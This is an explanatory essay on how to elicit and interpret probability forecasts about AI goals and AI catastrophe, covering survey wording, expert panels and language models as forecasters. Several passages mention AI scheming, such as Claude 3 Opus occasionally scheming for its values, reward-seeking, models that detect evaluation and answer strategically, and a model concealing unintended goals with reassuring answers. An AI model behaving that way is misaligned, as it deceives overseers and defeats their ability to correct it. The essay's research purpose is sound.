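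Kokotajlo's list sorts AIs by what they want, while the newer *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sorts them by how wanting it helped them through training. Most of his reinforcement row fits under the newer list's fitness-seekers, but schemers have no row of their own in his. A schemer's final goal could be power (which he would count under instrumentally convergent goals), paperclips (which he would count under "other"), or even an unintended version of what the developers asked for. The newer paper mentions that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, occasionally schemed for animal welfare in some contexts and for harmlessness in others.

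The newer division may be more useful for choosing safeguards, because it is a better guide to behaviour. Schemers would probably try to gain long-term power once deployed, whatever they wanted it for. Fitness-seekers would be somewhat likely to keep responding to the pressures that shaped them, which makes them easier to control.

However, these three kinds are not exhaustive, so a panel should not be asked to divide 100% among them. An AI with the motivations its developers intended would fit none of them. Such an AI usually earns slightly less than the maximum reward, because other systems can exploit graders' mistakes. Training could still produce it, since training doesn't fully maximise reward. A footnote adds further cases, such as an AI that cares only about internal signals that accompanied reward. A usable list of answers would also need at least "intended motivations" and "other".

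An older survey used answers that were meant to be mutually exclusive. In August 2020, a small team sent a questionnaire to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, 75 of whom replied, and published the results in 2021. The team asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause: a takeover by a single hostile superintelligence, many AIs accidentally trained to seek influence, AIs that pursue easily measured goals, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. A sixth option was "other".

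The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The five medians were close together even though individuals had strong and conflicting views. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

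All these figures are conditional on a catastrophe, so they don't show how likely the respondents thought one was.

The team defined a catastrophe "due to AI" very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read literally, this definition includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented if anyone had built it. When a reader pointed this out, the team replied that it had meant to include such cases but couldn't tell whether respondents had understood that. None of the five scenarios fits such a war, so a respondent who read the definition literally had a reason to assign more probability to "other".

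### How the list of answers changes the numbers

People give an event a different probability depending on how the list divides up the alternatives, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated it in 1978 with fault trees, branching diagrams of what can go wrong, that showed why a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed some major causes from the diagram, participants should have moved all the probability of those causes to the catch-all branch. They moved far too little, and gave much of it to the causes still shown.

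Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a description that spells out the parts brings to mind more reasons to believe it. People therefore tend to give death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" a higher probability than death from "a natural cause", although the two mean the same thing.

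Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued in 2005 that people also start from an even split among the listed answers and then adjust too little. If b is what a person would believe without the list, n is the number of answers, and w is the weight on the even split, this can be written as

stated probability = (1 − w) × b + w × (1/n).

Suppose a person believes an event has a 10% probability but gives a weight of 0.3 to an even split across the categories offered. With three categories, the person's answer is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 33.3%, or 17%. With six, it is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 16.7%, or 12%. The answer falls by almost a third even though the person has learned nothing new about the event.

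In the 2021 results, the average answers for the five scenarios were between 15% and 18%, close to the 16.7% that an even split among six options would give. This doesn't show that individuals were pulled toward an even split, because averages can also be even when individuals disagree in opposite directions. Under the formula, with a weight of 0.3 and six options, nobody would answer below 5%, even for a scenario they thought impossible, but 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario. If the even split affected these researchers, most of them must have given it less weight than 0.3, at least for the scenarios they found least likely.

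The best protection is to ask the question with two different lists of categories. If one group gets three categories and answers 17%, and a comparable group gets six and answers 12%, the gap of 5 points equals w × (1/3 − 1/6), so the weight w is 0.3. The formula then gives (17% − 10%) / 0.7, or 10%, as the belief behind both answers. This is a rough correction at best, because the groups will also differ for other reasons and the weight may vary from person to person. But if the two lists give nearly the same answer, the organisers can worry much less about how their choice of categories affects the result.

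A second remedy is to unpack "other". Kokotajlo names four possibilities within his catch-all category. An AI might take on a character from the science fiction in its training data, work out its own moral philosophy, converge on an objective morality if there is one, or end up with whatever goal is simplest. Larsen gave the whole category 90%. Suppose he were asked about the four separately and gave 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%. They could total at most 30%, so at least 60 percentage points would belong to something nobody had named. An interviewer should then ask what he has in mind. He might describe a seventh category that needs its own row, or he might think that lists like this one always miss something important.

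Unpacking an answer into its parts tends to raise its total probability, and can raise it too far. If an expert gives "other" 20% as a whole but gives its non-overlapping parts probabilities that add up to 45%, neither figure is automatically right. The expert should compare them and decide which to change.

Checking the sum of a forecaster's probabilities takes only a minute, and it works even when answers can overlap. If overlapping answers still cover every possibility, as in the AI Goals Forecast, their probabilities must total at least 100%. A fourth forecaster whose probabilities for the six rows totaled 70% would have made a mistake, unless they thought Agent-3 might have no goals at all.

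### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers repeatedly since 2016, deliberately varied the wording of its questions. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the surveys call high-level machine intelligence. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which the surveys call full automation of labour. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be little or no later than the first. Yet in each of the first three surveys, respondents asked about occupations gave a date decades later. This may be because "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons and priests, while "every task" makes them think of benchmarks. Whatever the reason, it would be a mistake to quote either date as what AI researchers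 expect.

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Some respondents were asked for the probability of a milestone within a fixed number of years, such as 20. Others were given a probability, such as 50%, and asked for the year by which the milestone would be that likely. Both forms ask for points on the same curve of probability over time, so a consistent person's answers should fit the same curve either way. Respondents who were given fixed years tended to give answers that implied later dates.

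A similar problem affected the surveys' questions about human extinction. Some respondents gave a probability that future advances in AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Others gave a probability for the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. The second is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, but its median was higher. Support theory predicts this, because naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the third survey over its extinction question. Part of the trouble is that a headline about "extinction" leaves out the other outcome in the question, a future in which humans survive without power.

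### Two panels and two meanings of catastrophe

In 2026, two expert panels published probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030 that seem impossible to reconcile. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland with 272 experts from 37 countries. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of 24 AI risks, if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. Its highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the institute's own expert panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of any kind at 0.3%, about a seventieth of the first panel's highest figure for a single risk.

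The institute defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or over 800 million people, within five years. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like privacy or democracy. They note this difference when comparing their results with earlier forecasting tournaments, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The lowest estimate matches the superforecasters' figure in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, which covers a 2022 tournament.

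The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also answered a question with a much lower threshold, so we can estimate how much the definition matters. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave 62% to an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, comes by 2031. (The report's wording leaves some doubt about whether the one in four is conditional, but the sentence before it in the report is conditional.) Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

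| Panel | What counts as a yes | By | Probability | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2030 | 0.3% | −2.5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | about 16% | −0.7 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | 21.5% | −0.6 |

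Lowering the bar moves the estimate from the institute's experts about nine-tenths of the way, in log-odds, to the other panel's highest figure. This shift overstates the effect of the definition because 50 deaths is a far lower bar than 1 million, but also understates it because the institute's lower bar doesn't include damage to privacy or democracy. The definitions could easily account for most of the gap, though the exact share is uncertain.

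The financial threshold probably matters more than the death threshold. On a dashboard of risk forecasts by language models, the Forecasting Research Institute treats 100,000 deaths and $220 billion in damage as equally severe, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, a loss of $100 billion is equivalent to about 45,000 deaths, so it is a much lower bar for "catastrophic" than 1 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and five such years would exceed $100 billion. Most of those losses may have nothing to do with AI, but an expert on AI-enabled fraud who added up losses over several years could forecast a catastrophe without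 expecting any single disaster.

Raising the threshold also left a gap in the scale. The next level down, "severe", ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls between two levels and respondents had to decide for themselves where to put it.

Some of the gap may come from how the experts answered. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An even split would put 20% on catastrophe. An expert who privately believed 0.3% but gave the even split a weight of 0.3 would write down 0.7 × 0.3% + 0.3 × 20%, or 6.2%. Even with new safeguards, the panel's average for catastrophe was at least 5% for each of the 24 risks. Either a pull toward an even split or real concern could produce that result, and nobody has measured the pull for this panel. Giving a second group a list that split "negligible" and "minor"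 into finer levels would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The two figures are also different kinds of average. Saeri and colleagues report the mean, and the institute reports the median. If nine experts say 0.3% and one says 30%, the median is 0.3% but the mean is about 3.3%, eleven times as high.

The conditions in a question also change the answers within a single panel. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to assume that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. They left "pragmatic" vague because they worried that a specific budget would anchor the answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked its panel to assume a speed of AI progress. The median chance of a catastrophe by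 2030 was 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Two experts who agree about both cases could still give very different overall answers if they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

The probabilities of the 18 risks also shouldn't be added up, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapons risk. If each risk had a 10% probability and all 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If they all came true together or not at all, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined probability, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated.

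News coverage presented the definition as narrower than it was. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported in its first line that experts saw a 20% chance that AI would either acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do mass harm that "could kill millions". An expert who expected $100 billion in losses and no deaths could have contributed as much to that figure as one who expected a pandemic.

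## Choosing whom to ask

Different groups of people can give very different answers to even a carefully worded question, so organisers have to decide whose beliefs they want. They can ask specialists in the subject, forecasters with a good record on other subjects, or language models, which are cheap to query and answer within minutes. None of these has a track record of predicting what goals a future AI will have.

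### How people become specialists

A specialist on AI goals knows the maze experiment and similar ones, understands how training works in practice, and has heard the main objections to each hypothesis. An outsider would need weeks to learn this much. But many specialists chose the field because of a view about the danger that they held before learning any of it.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 computer science students think AI will probably cause a catastrophe, and that 5% of these worried students go into AI safety research, but only 0.1% of the others do. Before any of them has done any research, the field has 50 worried members and 9 unworried ones, so about 85% of its members are worried, compared with 10% of the students.

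Selection can also work in the other direction. People who think AI is harmless are more willing to take jobs that make it more powerful, and their salaries then give them a reason to keep believing that.

Agreement among specialists is weaker evidence than it looks if they agreed before they became specialists. They may still be right, since those who were worried as students may have understood the arguments sooner. Organisers can ask each specialist what they believed when they entered the field and what has changed their mind since.

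### Who is invited and who replies

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical AI safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four replied, or about 38%. The median answer to the first question was 20% and the mean was about 30%. For the second, the median was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

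When fewer than half of the people invited reply, their answers put no limit on the median for the whole group. Bensinger invited 117 people, and 73 didn't reply. Those 73 could all have had lower credences than everyone who replied, or all higher, and either way the median for the 117 would have been the credence of someone who didn't reply. The mean is almost as uncertain. On the second question, the people who replied averaged 40%, but if the other 73 would have averaged 10%, the mean for the whole group would have been about 21%.

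The choice of whom to invite matters too. A questionnaire sent to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020 also included a question about the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%. This question covered deliberate misuse of AI, so the answers should, if anything, have been higher than those to Bensinger's second question. The two mailing lists also had four organisations in common.

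More of Bensinger's respondents worked at MIRI, which explains part of the gap. Of those who named an employer, 5 of 27 worked there, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey. The median answer from MIRI's respondents to his second question was 70%. But the median among respondents from other named organisations was still 26%, so MIRI's respondents can't account for the whole gap. Bensinger's recipients may also have known that he thought the risk was high. The other team asked people to choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem normal.

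Specialists may also adjust their answers to protect their reputations. One respondent to the 2020 questionnaire later wrote that it had felt odd to give 65% to things they expected reputable colleagues to put at 10%. They gave their real numbers anyway, believing the survey was anonymous.

Larger surveys of AI researchers have produced lower numbers. In October 2023, the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reached 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. A subset of 1,321 gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on a similar question among people who came to an event at Harvard University.

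| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 44 people working on long-term AI risk (2021) | The future is drastically worse because AI systems don't do what their deployers intend | 30% |
| 75 AI safety and governance researchers (2020) | An existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | 10% |
| 1,321 authors of AI papers (2023) | Extinction or severe loss of power | 5% |
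| Audience at a Harvard event, before it began | Extinction or severe loss of power | about 50% |

The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and offered ranges instead of a blank, and AI had advanced for more than two years in the meantime. But people who choose to attend an event about extinction by AI probably take the idea more seriously than most, so no one should quote their 50% as the view of the educated public.

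The 2023 survey team checked whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to respond. Most groups responded at similar rates, according to the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. This is reassuring about traits that organisers can observe in people who don't reply, but they can't observe those people's beliefs, so researchers worried about AI could still have been more likely to answer.

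AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a 2024 repeat of the survey. Its full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Opinions can still vary widely in a large survey. Hanania, a commentator, cites a December 2024 survey, without naming it, in which a quarter of researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

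### What divides the specialists

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out what explains this range. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read one of four randomly assigned passages about AI, and rated the statements again.

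The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Those who expected future AIs to have no goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves.

The average rating for "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. A panel with nine academics for every safety researcher would average 3.10, or slight agreement, while a panel with equal numbers of each would average 2.42, or clear disagreement. The organisers could therefore get either result by choosing whom to invite. The average for safety researchers is also uncertain, because there were only about ten of them and most came from the Cambridge fellowship under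 which Field ran the survey.

Many respondents didn't know the safety literature. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to seek things like power and self-preservation. Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism.

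The data support this only weakly. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who were already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety, which would produce the same correlation. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, reading about the dangers should have changed some minds, but Field found no clear effect from any of the passages. That test was weak, because the passages were short and only 87 people (about 22 per passage) continued past them.

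Asking about only one of the nine statements could have been misleading. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both (77% + 43% − 100%).

In Field's survey, about 37% of respondents agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own. Many of them would probably decline an invitation to estimate which goals a misaligned AI will have, because they reject the premise. The panel would then lose the people most likely to answer "none", and readers of its report would have no way to tell that such people exist.

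### Practised forecasters

Superforecasters, the top performers in scored tournaments, are used to expressing beliefs as probabilities, and few have careers that depend on a particular view of AI. They usually start with how often similar events have happened. This works well for elections and wars, but there are no past cases of superintelligent AI, and a forecaster who relies on history may give too little weight to something new. Most forecasters also know less than specialists about how AI systems are trained.

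The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, compared 89 superforecasters with 80 experts, some of whom specialised in AI and others in subjects such as nuclear war or pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams from their own group, and finally joined mixed teams. They wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuasive arguments. For forecasts that no one could score in time, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what others would say.

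After months of discussion, the median AI specialist put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The discussion had done little to bring the two groups together. If they had disagreed mainly because each knew facts that the other didn't, sharing those facts should have closed more of the gap. It seems more likely that they gave different weight to the same considerations, such as the long history of failed predictions of doom. Neither this result nor the organisers' later scoring of some short-range forecasts can settle which group is right about 2100.

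In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to continue through 2028. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the monthly surveys cover 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people are surveyed repeatedly, organisers can see who changes their mind and whose predictions come true.

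In the first three LEAP rounds, a person's profession explained little about their forecasts. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found statistically significant differences in 32, where chance alone would produce about 20. Yet experts disagreed widely. The most optimistic quarter gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved mathematics problems, by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less. A panel that includes several professions may therefore still lack variety of opinion. Field found large differences between groups, but compared safety researchers with everyone else and asked about danger, while these LEAP rounds were mostly about progress.

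LEAP has also shown that experts can be too cautious. In its 2025 rounds, only 23% of experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. Epoch AI, which publishes the problems, declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026. The institute that runs LEAP said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

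The panel thought a catastrophe by 2030 was more likely if progress is rapid, so experts who learn that progress is faster than they thought should, by their own reasoning, raise their estimates of the risk.

Superforecasters were at first more conservative than the experts where they disagreed. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. The survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, published a result for a new Anthropic model. People who answered later had evidence that earlier respondents lacked, so organisers should record when each person answered.

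The institute also corrected its report of one of LEAP's first results after readers pointed out an error. It had reported that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert could be 99% sure that 23% of the panel would choose it, so the answers weren't probabilities of rapid progress.

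### Language models as respondents

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed where estimates of AI risk could come from. The participants considered human specialists the most valid source, but said that few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. Language models are trained on much of what specialists have written, and they don't get tired. The participants were divided over using them as simulated experts, which some distrusted for lack of evidence.

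In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave a language model five expert roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and let the simulated experts revise their estimates after seeing a summary of the group's answers. They tested these panels on questions with known answers and compared them with human panels.

The researchers took the known answers from three published tests of how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. They hid one success rate, gave the panel the others with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing rate. The estimates of the two strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the mean of the other agents' rates would have been wrong by 12 to 20 points. When the researchers concealed the names of the agents and the tests,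 the estimates lost most of their accuracy, so the models had been using prior information about the agents.

The models' uncertainty estimates were less reliable. The simulated experts' ranges of plausible values contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies. In one, two groups of cybersecurity experts had estimated how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with help from AI systems of various strengths. The two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5.0. In another study, glaciologists had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050, under high warming, the two models gave medians of about 65 millimetres, while the glaciologists gave 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

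The models therefore did best when they could start from a known baseline, and they diverged when they had to extrapolate. Even in the cybersecurity tests, one of the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Answering a question about the goals of a superintelligent AI requires extrapolating far beyond anything in these studies.

Giving a model five roles doesn't produce five independent opinions. In the second cybersecurity study, different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.8. After the panellists saw each other's answers, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. An organiser who wants variety should use different models and compare their first answers before discussion, which makes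 the estimates look more certain than they are.

Models can also misread a question in the same way. In that study, the briefing gave the share of ransomware victims who pay, 30%, and the amount paid by those who do, $550,000. The question was about the second figure, but four out of five simulated experts on each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. When they stated the question more clearly, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Organisers could use models this way to find ambiguities before putting a question to human experts.

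### A dashboard of AI forecasts

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which publishes regular forecasts by four leading models. Its headline figure is their median probability that AI will cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity. The table compares this figure with LEAP experts' median answers to a similar question.

| By the end of | AIRO models | LEAP experts |
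|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 6%, so the other two must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the four forecasts are therefore fairly close, but this is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who worked separately. OpenAI and Anthropic made two models each, and all four were probably trained on many of the same books, papers and forum posts. If those texts exaggerate or understate the danger, all four forecasts could be wrong in the same direction.

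The institute takes the forecasts seriously because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. This is evidence of skill, but for both models and superforecasters it comes from questions that resolved fairly soon. The skills that help on such questions, like finding the latest news and knowing how often similar events occur, are less useful when there is no news and there are no similar events.

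Scores on resolved questions are also a poor measure of how well someone estimates very small probabilities. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 5% of the time. A forecaster who always says 5% will have an average Brier score of 0.0475, and one who always says 0.1% will average 0.0499. The second forecaster understates the risk fiftyfold, but the scores differ by only 0.0024. Someone could make this mistake about every rare event and still rank near the top of a tournament in which most questions are about more likely events.

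### Asking AI systems about AI goals

Kokotajlo and his co-authors asked language models about Agent-3. They removed their own guesses from the AI Goals Forecast, sent the document to Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, and asked for comments and credences. Kokotajlo discounts the replies because the framing of a question can strongly affect a model's answer.

The three models in the table gave between 10% and 35% to "other", while all three humans gave it at least 50%. The models had just read a document with long arguments for each named category and a shorter discussion of "other", so they may have given too little weight to possibilities the document left out.

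Claude's reply depended on whether the categories excluded one another. It called intended goals "more plausible when not treating as exclusive" and said that its numbers now felt "more accurate", which suggests that it was revising an earlier answer that the document doesn't include. Its published credences for the six categories add up to 290%, an average of 48% each. If it had first treated the categories as exclusive, its credences should have added up to 100%, an average of 17%. Clarifying the question would then have almost tripled its average credence without telling it anything new about AI. Organisers should ask a model both versions of the question in separate conversations, so that it can't adjust one answer to fit the other.

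These were models from early 2025, and newer ones may misread questions less often. Other problems may get worse as models improve. Jackson and colleagues call the use of AI to estimate AI risk circular, because the systems supplying the estimates are closely related to those whose dangers are in question. They also worry that more capable models will detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their answers strategically.

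Suppose a company trains a model to follow its Spec and to describe itself as following it. If we ask the model how likely such training is to produce unintended goals, it might answer 5% because that is its honest estimate, because training rewarded reassuring answers, or because it has acquired unintended goals and is trying to discourage people from looking for them. If it would answer 5% in all three cases, the answer can't help us tell which case we are in.

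Models may also repeat people's predictions about them. Kokotajlo describes a preliminary experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents about AIs that cheat to get reward, and the model became more likely to cheat. A published forecast of AI goals could therefore influence later models' answers and perhaps their goals. If a future model assigns reinforcement the same 50% probability that Kokotajlo did, it may have learned the number from him, so organisers shouldn't count it as a second opinion.

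### Putting a panel together

A list of arguments is a better starting point than a list of famous names. A panel on Agent-3's goals should include someone who expects it to pursue reinforcement, someone who expects the Spec to work, and someone who doubts that an AI will have goals at all. It also needs people who have trained AI agents and a few superforecasters who have no stake in the dispute.

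Adding more people who think alike hardly helps. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of n experts is about as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent experts, and a hundred are worth only 1.98. If the organisers chose ten people with more varied backgrounds and reduced the correlation to 0.2, the panel would be worth 3.6. Nobody can measure these correlations on an unstudied question, but people who trained together, work together or cite the same few essays probably make similar mistakes.

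A short invitation list also makes a high response rate easier to achieve. If 30 out of 40 people reply, the median for all 40 must lie between about a third and two-thirds of the way up the 30 ranked answers, however extreme the other ten people's views are. 111 replies from 1,090 invitations don't limit the median in this way. The organisers should record everyone they invited, who declined and why. They can also ask those who decline one quick question, such as whether their credence is above or below 10%.

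A report should give the results for each group and keep language models separate from humans. For example, it might say: "We invited 40 people and 30 replied. The median was 30% among 12 safety researchers, 5% among 12 other machine-learning researchers, and 1% among 6 superforecasters. Of the ten who declined, four said that the question made no sense." Readers can then use the figure from the group they trust most, and they know that four people rejected the question itself.

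## Making an order-of-magnitude estimate

Suppose a panel's organisers ask a member what share of misaligned AIs would value harm to others for its own sake. The question covers only AIs that would want the harm even if they gained nothing else from it, so an AI that might hurt people just because they get in the way of its gaining power wouldn't count. No study bears on this, and the member may at first think she has no idea.

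She can still make an order-of-magnitude estimate, where the goal is to be right to within about a factor of ten. A number this rough can be enough for a decision, as with the two colleagues' safeguard.

### Finding the nearest power of ten

People who say they have no idea usually know something. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give the example of a proposed magazine about raising exotic animals. Most people would say they couldn't guess its circulation, but they would agree that it lies between 1,000 and 100 million.

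The panel member can narrow down a probability in the same way. She takes a list of probabilities (1 in 2, 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000) and rules out those that are clearly too high or too low. To test one, she can use the marble gamble with ten-sided dice in place of the jar. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, explained probability with one such die in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Aschenbrenner (2021) answered those questions as a reviewer of Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report on whether AI systems might take power from humanity.

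The all-knowing judge picks a misaligned AI at random, counting each trained system once however many copies of it exist. The panel member can bet either that this AI values harm for its own sake or that a set of ten-sided dice all come up 1. The chance of all 1s is 1 in 10 with one die, 1 in 100 with two, and 1 in 1,000 with three. Suppose she would rather bet on the dice when there is one die and, less confidently, when there are two, but would rather bet on the AI when there are three. Her credence that the AI values harm for its own sake is then between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

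The geometric midpoint of that range is the square root of 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.3%, which is about a factor of three from each end. The ordinary midpoint, 0.55%, is less than a factor of two from the top but more than a factor of five from the bottom.

Dice help because most people have little feel for extreme numbers. A printing error in Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon's *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975) changed the number of handwritten postcards sent in for a Philadelphia radio contest from 66.5 million to 66.5 billion. MacGregor and Armstrong later admitted that other researchers had repeated the wrong figure in their own papers without questioning it. The panel member should also use either percentages or "1 in X" throughout, since the format can affect her answers.

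### Other routes to the same number

After writing down 0.3%, she should estimate the share again by a different route, and resist adjusting the second answer to fit the first.

The expert could use a reference class, a set of past cases that she considers comparable. Humans are a loose reference class for AIs. Suppose that 1 in 100 people want others to suffer even when they gain nothing by it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) AIs learn from text that people wrote, so she might start from 1% for AIs too. But human cruelty may come from evolved drives, such as a taste for revenge, that training need not give an AI.

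The choice of reference class can decide the answer. In his review, Aschenbrenner compared misaligned AI systems to China and Amazon, which he considers powerful misaligned agents. He thinks competition generally keeps such agents in check, so he expected people to be able to control a misaligned AI too. Carlsmith replied with the example of chimpanzees, which have lost power to humans as a whole even though humans constantly compete with each other and no single human has taken over the world. Neither class is obviously right, and somebody who considers only one will be too confident.

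Another method is to split the probability evenly over the possible answers. If an AI either values harm to others or doesn't, the probability that it values harm is 50%. If it could value harm to others, value their wellbeing or be indifferent, the probability is 33%, and with a list of fifty possible goals it is 2%. These estimates differ only because the possible answers were divided differently, and experts' credences depend on the partition in the same arbitrary way. An even split makes sense for a die because its faces are alike in every way that affects the result, but nobody has shown that the goals on a list are alike in this way.

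The rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century, also starts from an even split but then learns from experience. Suppose that something has happened s times in n trials. The rule gives the probability that it happens on the next trial as

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

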